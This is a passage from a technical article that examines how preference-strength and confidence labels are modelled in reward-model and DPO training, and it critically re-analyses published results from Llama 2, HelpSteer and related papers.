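But even with a fitted map, an analyst can find differences in noise that don't exist. Suppose the earlier person, who has a noise of 1 and says "sure" when the felt difference exceeds 1, judges many pairs with a gap of 0.5. They pick the better option in 82% of their "sure" answers and 61% of the rest. An analyst who fits a separate noise level to each group will get 0.54 and 1.74, a threefold difference, even though the noise was the same throughout. The "sure" answers are more accurate because they come from draws that happened to produce a large felt difference, and such draws more often favor the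 better option.

Dekker, Hess and colleagues (2015), in *Decision uncertainty in multi-attribute stated preference studies*, treat decision uncertainty as a hidden variable and model it together with people's choices in a survey about reducing flood risk. Accounting for how uncertainty changed people's behaviour raised the estimate of how much they would pay for protection. How analysts treat hesitant answers can therefore affect a survey's conclusions, even if it hardly changes how well the model fits.

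### What moves confidence besides the gap

Researchers can use confidence to detect differences in noise only if it varies between comparisons with the same reward gap. To check this, they need a measure of reward that doesn't come from the choices.

In one experiment in *Visual attention modulates the integration of goal-relevant evidence and not value*, 31 hungry people said how much they would pay for each snack in a set, under rules that made honesty the best strategy. They then chose between pairs of snacks and rated their confidence in each choice. In some blocks they picked the snack they wanted to eat, and in others the one they wanted to avoid. The researchers split the choices at the median confidence and plotted how often people chose the snack on the right against the difference between the prices they had stated. The curve was steeper for high-confidence choices, which means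 people's choices followed their stated prices more closely when they were more confident.

This is encouraging for a learner because confidence helps pick out the trustworthy answers. But it does not show that some comparisons are inherently noisier than others, because splitting by confidence will steepen the curve even if the noise never changes, as in the example with the gap of 0.5.

*An Empirical Test of the Role of Value Certainty in Decision Making* (Lee and Coricelli, 2020) comes closer to separating the two. It examines both how far apart the options' values were and how certain people were about each value. Someone may know exactly how much they like apples but have only a vague idea of how much they like a fruit they last ate years ago. This certainty influenced how consistently people chose and how confident they felt about their choices. It belongs to the option, so a lucky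 draw during a particular choice can't explain it. The study supports the idea that some comparisons are noisier than others, and that people partly know which ones.

Confidence also responds to factors largely unrelated to the gap or the noise. *Neural and computational underpinnings of biased confidence in human reinforcement learning* studied people who learned the values of options by trial and error. The difference between the two values and the value of the chosen option together best explained their confidence. So people were more confident when choosing between two good options than between two bad ones with the same gap.

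If this also holds for vibrations, a confidence map will give more weight to comparisons among the vibrations a person likes. That may do little harm when the aim is to find a favourite, but it would distort an estimate of how noisy the person's choices are.

### Do hesitant people change their answers?

A more direct test is to ask the same question twice. Enke and Graeber (2023) did this in *Cognitive Uncertainty*, using online experiments on economic decisions. In one experiment, 500 people said how much money they would accept in place of a lottery ticket, such as a 35% chance of winning $20. They then gave the percent chance that their true valuation was within 50 cents of their answer. In another, 500 people estimated the probability that coloured balls came from one of two bags, then said how likely it was that the correct answer was within one percentage point of theirs.

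People answered some of the problems twice, without being warned of the repeats. The more uncertain they had said they were, the more their two answers tended to differ. The rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists are in the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated, was 0.27 for lotteries and 0.30 for the bags. These relationships are real but modest. The correlations probably understate them, because the difference between just two answers is a crude measure of how much a person's answers vary.

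The uncertainty ratings were fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.70 between the first and second rating of the same lottery and 0.68 for the same bag problem. But just over half of the variation in ratings came from stable differences between people. Some of the link between uncertainty ratings and changed answers may therefore exist because people who are more hesitant in general are also noisier in general. A map from ratings to noise must also identify which of one person's answers are less reliable.

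A shared map from confidence to noise is a problem because people differ in how much uncertainty they report. Women reported 5 to 11 percentage points more uncertainty than men, so a fixed map would give women's answers less weight even if those answers were just as consistent.

Enke and Graeber also made a problem harder without changing what was at stake. Some people saw a 10% chance of winning written as "(7×6/2 − 11)%", which made them more uncertain about their valuation of the lottery. This is good evidence that stated uncertainty responds to the difficulty of judging as well as to the options themselves.

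However, difficulty also biased the answers. When people reported no uncertainty, raising the chance of winning by 10 percentage points raised their valuation by about 7% of the prize. When they reported 50% uncertainty, it raised the valuation by only about 4%. Uncertain people valued unlikely wins too highly and likely wins too little, as if drawn towards a middling answer. Because these errors consistently lean towards the middle, they don't cancel out over many answers in the way a learner that only adds more noise assumes.

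*Cognitive Uncertainty in Intertemporal Choice* (Enke and Graeber) studies choices between smaller payments soon and larger ones later. People's stated uncertainty helped explain why their choices were often circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A, which is a typical result of noise. People who were nervous about making mistakes were also twice as likely to follow expert advice to be more patient.

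The wording of the question affects what we can learn from a rating. "Very sure" has no fixed meaning, but someone who says there is an 80% chance that their valuation is within 50 cents of the truth has implied a noise of about 39 cents, if errors follow a bell curve. For a comparison, the closest equivalent is asking how likely the person would be to pick the same option again. The answer gives only the ratio of the gap between the options' values to the noise, because the question includes no amount of reward.

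### Confident, consistent and wrong

Overconfidence is easy to define when there is a right answer, because people who say they are 90% sure should be right nine times out of ten. With preferences, researchers have to use a substitute for the right answer, such as prices the person gave earlier, a repeated choice or somebody else's judgement. *Sources of confidence in value-based choice* points out that most of what we know about confidence comes from perceptual tasks, in which the experimenter controls the evidence.

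In some of those tasks, confidence can change while accuracy stays the same. In *Confidence drives a neural confirmation bias*, the researchers altered what 28 people saw in a way that made them slightly more confident but no more accurate. Those whose confidence rose more were less likely to change their minds afterwards (correlation −0.69). If the same happens with vibrations or chatbot answers, a display that raises only people's confidence would make a confidence map assign less noise to choices that are just as noisy.

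Another perceptual study, *Neural Mechanisms Underlying Metacognitive Processes in Sequential Decision-Making*, found that people were more confident on average when they were right. But when they were confident about a wrong first decision, they tended to repeat it, whereas low confidence helped them catch the error.

This complicates using repeated questions to check confidence ratings. Someone who remembers feeling sure may give the same answer again for that reason alone, which will make the rating look better calibrated than it is. Leaving a long gap between the two questions or swapping the positions of the options should help. The controller study swapped the positions in its repeated pair, but with one repetition per person it could only detect gross inconsistency.

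### Fitting the map to one person

Zhang and colleagues suggest that future systems could calibrate the map for each user or adjust it during the session. Either would take a lot of data, particularly for the top rating. Suppose someone is right 95% of the time when "very sure". After 20 such answers, the standard error of their estimated accuracy is about 5 percentage points, so their true accuracy could plausibly be 90% or 99%. Reducing the error to 1 point takes about 475 answers, and the researchers also need to know which were right.

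Pooling data from many users gives enough to fit an average map, which each person's answers could then adjust slightly. A minimum noise level well above 0.01 would also limit the damage from any single overconfident answer. Another option is to look for signs of certainty that don't rely on self-report. In *Choice certainty in Discrete Choice Experiments*, Uggeldahl, Jacobsen and colleagues (2016) tracked respondents' eye movements, but this improved their model only slightly, if at all. Response times predicted stated certainty better.

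Results from OpenAI's summarisation project, which set a separate confidence threshold for each labeler, also support discounting hesitant answers mildly rather than severely. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports that low-confidence labels were less useful than the others but still worth including in the training data.

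## How do strength labels enter language-model training?

Developers usually turn each strength label into a number and put it into the training loss, the penalty that training is meant to reduce. The number can be a margin, a weight or a target probability. Some newer methods learn cutpoints or noise scales instead. Almost all methods set the noise scale s to 1 for every comparison, so the developer's numbers help determine the size of the learned reward gaps.

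The plain loss ignores strength. If Δ is the gap between the reward model's scores for the chosen and rejected answers, the loss for one comparison is

−log σ(Δ)

If 75% of annotators prefer A to B, the total loss is smallest when σ(Δ) = 0.75, which gives a gap Δ of 1.10. This gap is the log-odds of choosing A over B, or the reward gap in units of noise.

### Margins

*Llama 2* subtracts a margin m from the gap:

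−log σ(Δ − m)

Meta wanted its reward model to score two answers further apart when annotators saw a bigger difference between them, so it tried two sets of margins for its four labels. From "significantly better" down to "negligibly better/unsure", the small margins were 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and the large ones were 3, 2, 1 and 0.

Suppose again that 75% of annotators prefer A, and that every vote, including those for B, has a margin of 1. The margin raises the best-fitting reward gap from 1.10 to 1.78 even though the annotators made the same choices, so it changes the reward scale without measuring it.

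The margins also affect the relative sizes of the gaps. Suppose two pairs both split 75 to 25, but annotators call their choice "significantly better" in the first and "slightly better" in the second. The small margins give gaps of 1.78 and 1.29, a ratio of about 1.4. The large margins give 3.7 and 1.78, a ratio of about 2.1. We can't determine from the annotators' answers which ratio is right.

The margin loss isn't based on a complete model of how people choose. With a gap of 1 and a margin of 1, it gives a vote for A a 50% probability and a vote for B 12%, leaving 38% unassigned. These are the probabilities that the felt difference exceeds 1 in each direction. For the top label, this matches the ordered logit model with a cutpoint of 1. A "slightly better" label should also mean that the felt difference was not very large, but the margin loss has no upper limit, so the label always pushes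 the gap up, only less strongly than a higher label would.

### Weights

The NVIDIA team behind HelpSteer2 moved the number outside the logarithm. The scaled loss of Wang and colleagues is

−m × log σ(Δ)

where m is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". They describe this as sampling the stronger pairs repeatedly, so a "much better" pair counts as if it appeared three times. The loss does not require the gap to reach any particular size.

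If every vote on a pair has a weight of 3, the best-fitting gap stays at 1.10, because the votes for A and B both count three times. Doubling every weight in the dataset doesn't change the best fit either, whereas doubling every margin does. Weights change the gap when they differ between the two sides. If 75% of annotators call A "much better" and 25% call B "slightly better", the weighted votes split 9 to 1, and the gap rises to 2.20. HelpSteer publishes one averaged label per pair, so in practice the weights differ across similar pairs instead of within one pair.

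It's tempting to read the weight as a rationality β, since both give some comparisons more influence. But β goes inside the logarithm:

−log σ(βΔ)

With β = 3, the 75% split fits a gap of 0.37, a third of the plain value, because a smaller gap produces the same split when choices are more consistent. A weight of 3 leaves the gap at 1.10, because it counts each vote three times without treating the votes as less random, as β = 3 does.

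Weighting the loss and raising β can look the same early in training. When the gap is 0, a weight of 3 and a β of 3 both give the loss a steepness of 1.5, which determines how strongly training widens the gap. Once the gap reaches 1, the steepness is 0.81 with the weight but only 0.14 with β, because the choice is already very likely under β = 3. Near a gap of 0, a vote with β = 3 also carries nine times the information of an ordinary vote, not three times. So weighting the loss doesn't capture a developer's belief that strong ratings mark less noisy choices.

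### Soft labels

A third method turns the label into a target probability p:

−p × log σ(Δ) − (1 − p) × log σ(−Δ)

The second term penalises gaps that are too large, so the loss is smallest when σ(Δ) = p. Afsharrad and colleagues credit the method to a 2024 paper by Gunter and colleagues and give 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 as example targets for four grades. For pairs with one label each, these targets produce fitted gaps of 2.94, 1.73, 1.10 and 0.62. The developer therefore sets the whole reward scale before anyone labels a pair. Raising the top target from 0.95 to 0.99 would increase the top gap to 4.60, although both targets seem reasonable for "significantly better".

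In *Margin Matching Preference Optimization*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2024) calculate the target as σ(γm), where m is the difference in quality between two answers and γ is what they call the rationality coefficient. The fitted reward gap is then γm. If two answers differ by 2 rating points, a γ of 0.5 gives a gap of 1 and a γ of 2 gives a gap of 4. The developer tunes γ, which converts rating points into reward and, despite its name, doesn't measure how consistently anyone chose.

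### When is a rating a probability?

Soft labels have a clear justification if ratings are unbiased estimates of how often people would choose A. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, make this their only assumption about the ratings. They code a rating as a number Z between 0 and 1, and assume that its average equals the share of the population that prefers A:

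average of Z = P(A preferred to B)

Their five-grade example codes "better" as 1, "slightly better" as 0.75, "same" as 0.5, "slightly worse" as 0.25 and "worse" as 0. They compare this to a country fair where 787 people guessed the weight of an ox. Individual guesses were often far off, but the average was 1,197 pounds, one pound less than the ox's actual weight.

Suppose annotators must choose between responses A and B, and 80% choose A. If A counts as 1 and B as 0, the average is 0.8. If annotators can also say "same", which counts as 0.5, they might rate A "better" 60% of the time and "same" 40%, which also averages 0.8. With unlimited data, both kinds of labels lead to the same reward model, but the ratings vary less. After 100 answers, the standard error is 4 percentage points for the choices and about 2.4 for the ratings. Liu and colleagues prove a general version of this advantage,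 using a measure of how easily a model can fit random noise.

The assumption therefore makes ratings a more efficient way to estimate the choice rate, but it also prevents them from separating noise from reward scale, at least with this loss. The loss depends only on the average rating, and if that average always equals the choice rate, it determines only the ratio Δ/s.

If the assumption fails, the errors don't cancel out. Suppose 75% of annotators prefer A and 25% prefer B, but all of them are cautious and say "slightly", which counts as 0.75 for an annotator who prefers A and 0.25 for one who prefers B. The average rating is 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.625, which gives a log-odds gap of 0.51 instead of 1.10. Adding more annotators who are equally cautious would reduce the random variation around 0.51 but wouldn't bring the estimate closer to 1.10.

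The assumption that an answer's average rating matches the share of people who would choose it can hold for one pair and fail badly for another. Of the two answers that differed by one misspelling, over 99% of people would choose the correctly spelled one, so its average rating should be above 0.99. But an honest annotator calls it "slightly better", which is coded as 0.75. The fitted gap is about 1.1, while the log-odds of the choice are 5. For the dosage answers, annotators might call whichever dose they favour plainly "better", and the ratings would average the correct 62%.

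Liu and colleagues suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of the population would prefer the answer. Under this rule, an annotator should call the correctly spelled answer "better", however trivial the mistake. The rule makes the assumption more plausible, but annotators must now guess other people's choices instead of reporting how large the difference is.

### Learned cutpoints

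Afsharrad and colleagues replace the hand-picked numbers with the ordered logit model. For a label that covers felt differences between the cutpoints c₁ and c₂, the loss is

−log [σ(c₂ − Δ) − σ(c₁ − Δ)]

Training keeps the learned cutpoints in order by setting each one to the previous one plus a positive amount. The developer can make the cutpoints for A and B mirror images or learn each side separately.

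With cutpoints, a middle label pulls the gap towards a middle value, which a margin does not do. If "better" covers felt differences from 1 to 2, its loss is smallest when the gap is 1.5. The top label has no upper cutpoint, so it still pushes the gap up without limit. Afsharrad and colleagues also test a loss that adds a penalty for every cutpoint on the wrong side of the gap, so it penalizes a miss by three grades more than a miss by one.

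The model still assumes one noise scale and shared cutpoints, which is a bigger problem with HelpSteer's averaged labels. A 0 in those labels means that annotators disagreed, but the model's middle category represents a small perceived difference.

### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the chatbot on the comparisons directly. It treats an answer as having a high reward if the chatbot has become more likely to give it than the reference model, usually the chatbot before this training. The gap is

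Δ = λ × (log-ratio of the chosen answer − log-ratio of the rejected answer)

where each log-ratio is the logarithm of the answer's probability under the chatbot divided by its probability under the reference model. As before, λ is the weight on the drift penalty. The loss is again −log σ(Δ), so developers can add margins or weights in the same way.

In DPO, the reward scale determines how far training moves the chatbot from the reference model. With λ = 0.1, a reward gap of 1.10 requires making the chosen answer about 59,000 times more likely, relative to the rejected one, than it was under the reference model. Such factors are less extreme than they sound because they compare probabilities of whole answers. Adding a margin of 1 to every vote on the 75% pair raises the factor to about 55 million.

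The two rules in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* also divide by a learned scale q for each prompt. One uses (Δ − m)/q inside σ, and the other uses Δ/q − m. The table shows the best-fitting gap under each loss when 75% of annotators prefer A, 25% prefer B, and everyone calls their choice "slightly better".

| Loss | Number used for "slightly better" | Best-fitting gap |
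|---|---|---|
| Plain | None | 1.10 |
| Small margin | 1/3 | 1.29 |
| Large margin | 1 | 1.78 |
| Scaled | Weight of 1 | 1.10 |
| Soft label | Target of 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Ordered logit | Felt differences from 0 to 1 | 0.26 |
| (Δ − m)/q | Margin of 1, q = 2 | 2.79 |
| Δ/q − m | Margin of 1, q = 2 | 3.56 |

The ordered logit gives the smallest gap because nobody chose "strongly". With the noise and the cutpoint both fixed at 1, only a small gap comes close to explaining the absence of "strongly" labels. If the cutpoint were learned, it would rise during training, and the gap would rise with it.

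The learned scale q comes from the training process and need not equal the annotators' noise. The researchers split the prompts into five groups, train five pilot chatbots on four groups each, and calculate each pilot's gaps on the remaining group. They then train a network to predict a q that makes the loss on these gaps small, with a penalty for values of q far from 1.

If the margin is 1, a small q reduces the loss when a pilot's gap is 3, and a large q reduces it when the gap is −1. So q is high for the kinds of prompts where the pilots' gaps fall short of the margins. A margin that is too large for its label could therefore raise q even if the annotators were consistent.

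### Asking which preference is stronger

Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, avoid choosing a margin for each label. They propose asking annotators which of two preferences is stronger: A over B, or C over D. If A over B is stronger, the model's current gap between C and D becomes the margin for A and B:

−log σ(Δ of the stronger pair − Δ of the weaker pair)

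Training treats the weaker pair's gap as a fixed number, because otherwise the model could reduce the loss by reversing its ranking of C and D.

This removes the cutpoints, so nobody has to decide where "slightly" ends. It doesn't provide a unit of reward, since doubling all the gaps leaves their order unchanged. In the DPO version, the margins could grow without limit and make training unstable, so the developer sets a maximum.

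In the main experiments, the researchers used the scores that language models had given to answers in the UltraFeedback dataset to work out which preference was stronger, then discarded the scores. No person compared any preferences in these experiments. A further experiment used a language model as the annotator.

### Margins that come from a model

Many margins in published work come from models, which matters when we use them to study noise. In *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (Qin, Feng and Yang, 2024), GPT-4 sorted pairs into four grades much like Meta's, and the researchers used the results as margins. If GPT-4 gives a pair the same grade every time, that shows GPT-4 is consistent, but not how consistently people would choose.

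A developer who uses a model's grades still has to choose a number for each one. Suppose GPT-4o sorts pairs into three grades, and the developer codes them as 1, 3 and 10 instead of 1, 2 and 3. In the scaled loss, a top-grade pair then counts as much as ten bottom-grade pairs instead of three. If three-quarters of similar pairs favour A at the top grade and the other quarter favour B at the bottom grade, the fitted gap between A and B is 3.40 with the 1, 3, 10 coding and 2.20 with the 1, 2, 3 coding.

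Qin and colleagues also propose a margin that needs no grades. For each batch of training pairs, they calculate the reward model's average score gap and use it as the margin for every pair whose gap is below the average. If the gaps in a batch are 0.2, 0.5, 1.1 and 2.2, the average is 1, so the first two pairs get a margin of 1 and the others get none. A pair that annotators would call "negligibly better" gets no margin in *Llama 2*, but would probably get one here. The method spreads the scores out without adding information about what people want.

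*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) also calculates preference strength instead of asking annotators for it, and combines the resulting margins with soft labels. Lambert lists other methods that build reward differences into DPO-style training, including one that uses a reward model's scores. These methods can be sensible engineering, but their margins are at best indirect evidence of how noisy the annotators were.

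### What developers did in 2025 and 2026

Meta kept collecting four grades of preference strength for Llama 3 but, according to Lambert, removed the margin from the loss. Liu and colleagues report that Llama 3's training treated "significantly better" and "better" as the same and discarded comparisons with the two weaker grades. This is equivalent to giving strong preferences a weight of 1 and weak ones a weight of 0.

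Filtering was still in use in late 2026. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) keeps only pairs whose rubric scores differ by a minimum amount. A minimum of 1 point left 148,764 pairs and a minimum of 5 left 1,815. The loss does not use the score difference directly. At the first update, the chatbot is identical to the reference model, so every remaining pair has the same influence.

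NVIDIA kept the scaled loss for the conventional reward models it trained on HelpSteer3. The dataset's annotators came from two companies. Those who rated the general, science and coding answers most often said "better", while those who rated the multilingual answers gave more hedged judgements. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first company may have trained its annotators to make stronger judgements, or that the multilingual prompts may have been easier and produced more similar answers. The loss gives a "better" pair twice the weight of a "slightly better" one, regardless of the reason for the difference.

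Developers now train language models to produce preference-strength grades themselves. A generative reward model describes the strengths and weaknesses of two answers before it scores them. The one in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) rates each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 5, then compares the two on a scale from 1 (the first is far better) to 6 (the second is far better). NVIDIA trained it by reinforcement learning, with a penalty equal to the sum of the absolute errors in the three scores, plus 10 points for breaking the format.

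This penalty doesn't train the model to express doubt. Suppose that for pairs like the dosage answers, 62% of the labels are 1 and 38% are 6. Predicting 1 gives an average error of 1.9, and predicting 3 gives 2.4. The best prediction is therefore 1, "far better", even though more than a third of the labels are at the opposite extreme. Absolute error is lowest at the median label, however widely the others are spread. NVIDIA also hid some of the spread when it cleaned the HelpSteer2 data, by removing the 10% of tasks where even the three most similar ratings differed by more than two points.

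When this model scores a chatbot's answers during training, the comparison grade is used only to break ties in helpfulness. If both answers score 4 for helpfulness and the comparison grade is 2, the formula adds 1.5 to the first score and subtracts 1.5 from the second, for a difference of 3. If the helpfulness scores are 4 and 3, the difference is only 1, whatever the comparison grade.

NVIDIA adds bonuses for short answers and short reasoning to these scores. Each bonus has a weight of 0.5, or half a point on the helpfulness scale, so how much quality the chatbot should give up for brevity depends on what annotators meant by a point.

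*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses the same kind of judge but compares every pair of sampled answers, whereas *Nemotron 3 Nano* compared each of its 16 answers with only two others to save computation. The judge in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) also gives two helpfulness scores and a relative grade. It earns 4 points for picking the better answer and loses points for missing the exact grades.

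The second part of that reward lets the model learn even when all the judgements of a pair pick the same side, which happened in 78% of cases. The training method learns from differences between several judgements of the same pair, and the grades could still differ in those cases. The developers call this term "calibration", but it measures how close the grade is to the label, not whether the judge is right as often as its confidence implies.

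Other developers use less detailed labels. The judge in *Each Prompt Matters* (2025) answers only A, B or tie. When a reference answer is available, the chatbot gets a reward of 1 for matching or beating it and 0 otherwise, so a narrow win counts as much as a large one.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) comes closest to keeping the uncertainty. Its reward model gives each answer a probability for every rating on a fixed scale, then calculates how likely one answer is to outscore the other. A wide spread across ratings can represent doubt or disagreement. Some training data also label individual answers as good, normal or bad. These labels help tie the ratings to absolute quality, but they don't record how strongly anyone preferred one answer to another.

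## Do strength labels improve reward models?

Strength labels have raised reward models' accuracy by a percentage point or two in some controlled comparisons and not at all in others. Most tests only check whether a model gives a higher score to the answer a person preferred. A model can do this without predicting how strong the preference was, so higher accuracy is weak evidence that it has learned anything about noise.

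### Meta's margins

Meta trained one version of its helpfulness reward model without margins, one with the small margins and one with the large margins. *Llama 2* reports how often each version agreed with the annotators on held-out pairs.

| Margins | "Significantly better" | "Better" | "Slightly better" | "Negligibly better/unsure" | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1% | 66.9% | 59.8% | 54.5% | 62.5% |
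| Small | 80.4% | 67.3% | 60.4% | 55.0% | 63.0% |
| Large | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |

The small margins added half a point overall and 1.3 points on the pairs with the strongest label. The large margins did slightly better than the small ones on those pairs, but slightly worse than no margins on the closest pairs.

The half-point difference could be due to chance. Meta held out 1,000 comparisons from each of 14 weekly batches. If this test used all 14,000, an accuracy of 63% would have a standard error of 0.4 points. Testing every version on the same pairs makes the comparison more precise than that, but Meta reports no confidence interval for the difference.

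The margins had a more obvious effect on the reward scale. They pushed the scores towards two extremes, and the large margins pushed them further. Meta warned that reinforcement learning can be sensitive to this kind of change and suggested more work on calibrating rewards.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta later removed the margin because it improved results less as the amount of data grew, but gives no figures.

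There are at least two plausible reasons for the shrinking gains. First, a strength label carries more information than a choice alone, which helps most when choices are scarce. With enough choices, a model can learn without strength labels which kinds of answer people almost always prefer. Second, the mix of labels may have changed. During the Llama 2 project, "significantly better" became rarer as the chatbot improved, and the margins had helped most on pairs with that label.

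### Three losses on the same pairs

Wang and colleagues compared the plain, margin and scaled losses by training a Llama 3.1 model with 70 billion parameters on the same 6,766 HelpSteer2 pairs. They tested the resulting reward models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts that each come with a better and a worse answer. The overall score is the average of the accuracies in four categories.

| Loss | Starting from the chat model | Starting from a model trained to predict helpfulness ratings |
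|---|---|---|
| Plain | 91.5% | 92.7% |
| Margin | 91.5% | 93.0% |
| Scaled | 92.7% | 93.7% |

The scaled loss, which weights comparisons by preference strength, gave the highest score from both starting points, but it helped no more than a better starting point did. It raised the first score from 91.5% to 92.7%, and keeping the plain loss but starting from the ratings model gave the same gain. The ratings model scored 93.0% on its own, and only the scaled loss, when started from that model, improved on it.

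The plain and margin losses tied overall but differed considerably within categories. The margin version did better on safety (94.6% against 90.5%) and worse on reasoning (94.8% against 97.9%). The researchers picked the best learning rate for each loss separately, which may account for some of these differences. With category differences this large in both directions, an average gain of 1.2 points from one training run is not very convincing.

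Wang and colleagues also used the three losses to train chatbots by DPO. They concluded that the scaled version was best and that this showed the importance of modelling strength. But the plain, margin and scaled versions scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9 on the chatbot benchmark Arena Hard, with intervals of about three points either way, and 40.4, 41.1 and 41.0 on AlpacaEval, with standard errors of about 1.7. The scaled version led more clearly on MT Bench (8.74 against 8.66 for the plain version), but the researchers had also used MT Bench to select which checkpoints to keep.

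### Learned cutpoints on three models and two datasets

Afsharrad and colleagues trained three smaller open models on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, and tested them on RewardBench and RM-Bench, which also asks a model to pick the better of two answers. The table compares their best method, the ordered logit with mirror-image cutpoints, with the best of the margin, scaled and soft-label losses in each setting.

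| Training data | Model | RM-Bench: ordered logit | RM-Bench: best other loss | RewardBench: ordered logit | RewardBench: best other loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | Llama | 65.1% | 65.7% (margin) | 84.3% | 80.2% (margin) |
| HelpSteer2 | Mistral | 64.7% | 63.0% (scaled) | 77.9% | 80.0% (scaled) |
| HelpSteer2 | Zephyr | 63.7% | 62.7% (soft label) | 76.8% | 80.7% (soft label) |
| HelpSteer3 | Llama | 67.6% | 67.3% (scaled) | 80.7% | 80.5% (soft label) |
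| HelpSteer3 | Mistral | 60.1% | 62.0% (margin) | 74.9% | 75.6% (scaled) |
| HelpSteer3 | Zephyr | 61.5% | 60.9% (margin) | 76.4% | 73.0% (scaled) |

The ordered logit scored higher than the best rival loss in seven of the twelve comparisons and lower in five. This is a hard standard, since nobody knows in advance which loss will do best. Averaged over all twelve, the ordered logit scored 71.1%, the scaled loss 69.4%, the margin loss 69.1% and soft labels 66.8%.

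These main results include no model trained with the plain loss, so a developer can use them to choose between ways of using strength labels, but not to decide whether to use the labels at all. The comparison may also favour the ordered logit a little. The researchers tuned the penalty on its cutpoints for each model and dataset, and their list of tuned settings does not include the other methods' margins, weights or target probabilities.

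A second version of the ordered logit learned the cutpoints on each side separately. It averaged 67.6%, worse than the hand-picked margins and weights. Afsharrad and colleagues take this as evidence that people's preferences are symmetric. But if preferences are symmetric, the second version should have learned nearly symmetric cutpoints and scored about the same as the first, since it has only three extra numbers to learn from thousands of pairs. Unstable training or bad luck seems a likelier cause of the 3.5-point drop.

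### Moving every label by one level

Afsharrad and colleagues tested how well the ordered logit copes with bad labels by corrupting the HelpSteer2 training data in two ways. In one test, they randomly moved labels one level up or down, so that "better" became either "slightly better" or "much better". In the other, they replaced labels with random ones. They then retrained the Llama model and ran both benchmarks again.

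| Labels corrupted | Moved one level: RewardBench | Moved one level: RM-Bench | Replaced at random: RewardBench | Replaced at random: RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3% | 65.4% | 84.3% | 65.4% |
| 25% | 82.8% | 67.3% | 80.4% | 65.5% |
| 50% | 82.9% | 66.9% | 75.7% | 62.9% |
| 75% | 80.8% | 65.5% | 72.2% | 59.7% |
| 100% | 84.6% | 64.7% | 53.2% | 45.2% |

Moving every label by one level barely changed the benchmark scores, although it destroyed much of the information about strength, because a label of "better" could have started as "slightly better" or "much better". Replacing labels at random lowered the scores to roughly chance, and it often turns a preference for A into a preference for B, which a one-level move never does. The scores therefore depend on the direction of the labels and hardly at all on their strength.

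Afsharrad and colleagues suggest that the learned cutpoints absorbed the shifts. Cutpoints can absorb a consistent bias, such as an annotator who always exaggerates, but these shifts were as likely to go up as down. They more likely cancelled out over many similar pairs. This would also explain why the model still predicted strength on clean validation data about as accurately as before.

A test with consistently exaggerated labels would be more revealing. Suppose annotators say "better" when they mean "slightly better", and "much better" when they mean "better". A model trained on their labels could predict strengths one level too high and still rank every benchmark pair correctly, so its benchmark score would not show the error.

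The model scored 80.8% on RewardBench with three-quarters of the labels shifted and 84.6% with all of them shifted. Shifting more labels should not help, so the 3.8-point rise probably reflects chance differences between training runs and gives a rough idea of their size. Only two of the twelve gaps between the ordered logit and its best rival are larger than 3.8 points, and the experiments used only one random seed.

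A simple control would be to shuffle the strengths among the training pairs, keeping the direction of each preference, and repeat the training with several seeds. If the shuffled strengths worked as well as the real ones, the benefit would have to come from the form of the loss. This could well happen with the ordered logit, because its middle categories and its penalty both discourage extreme rewards, whatever the labels mean.

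### Smaller mistakes or a smaller unit?

Afsharrad and colleagues compare the ordered logit with the plain loss in one setting, using Llama and HelpSteer2. The plain model ranked 433 RewardBench pairs wrongly and the ordered logit 282, or 35% fewer. This is the paper's best evidence that strength labels help at all. These may not be the same trained models as in the main results, because 282 mistakes in 2,985 pairs is an accuracy of 90.6%, while the ordered logit's category average was only 84.3%.

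The researchers put more emphasis on the size of the mistakes. They measure it by the error margin, which is the reward gap between the two answers when a model prefers the wrong one. The average error margin fell from 3.827 with the plain loss to 0.501 with the ordered logit, which they describe as an 87% reduction in severity.

However, the two losses put rewards on different scales, because only the ordered logit has a penalty that keeps its rewards small. If we divide all of the plain model's scores by 7.6, every ranking stays the same and its average error margin falls to 0.50, equal to the ordered logit's. Its largest error margin falls from about 20 to 2.6, close to the ordered logit's largest of about 2.5. Most or all of the 87% reduction could therefore come from the difference in scale.

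Afsharrad and colleagues worry that a reward model's large mistakes will mislead a chatbot during reinforcement learning. But developers usually normalise the scores first, which removes differences due only to their unit. The raw scores are often hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues' best reward model scored RewardBench answers from −33.5 to 2.7, and they caution that a score is meaningful only when compared with the scores of other answers to the same prompt.

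A fairer comparison would divide each model's error margins by its typical gap on the pairs it ranks correctly. Another would convert the score gaps to probabilities. With the noise scale set to 1, a gap of 3.827 means that the model assigns 98% probability to the wrong answer, and a gap of 0.501 means that it assigns 62%. That difference matters to anyone who uses the probabilities, but looking only at mistakes always favours the less confident model. A model that assigns 62% probability to each of its rankings and is right about 90% of the time is also badly calibrated, so the check has to include the correct answers.

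### Predicting the rating itself

Afsharrad and colleagues also measured how often the ordered logit predicts the exact rating, which is closer to a test of strength. They report exact matches for about 55% of the HelpSteer3 validation data and 29.7% of 448 HelpSteer2 test pairs. Predictions were within one level of the true rating about 85% of the time on HelpSteer3 and 72.5% of the time on HelpSteer2.

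HelpSteer3 has more than four times as many training pairs as HelpSteer2, which probably explains part of the difference. The model seems to have memorised many of the HelpSteer2 ratings, since it exactly predicted 60.2% of the ratings it had trained on.

Accuracy also depends on how often each label occurs. In HelpSteer2, 22% of the published labels are 0, and another 33% are −1 or +1. If the test pairs have a similar mix of labels, a model that always answers 0 would be exactly right 22% of the time and within one level 55% of the time. The ordered logit beats this by about 8 points on exact matches and 17 points within one level. We can't judge HelpSteer3's 55% without the same baseline.

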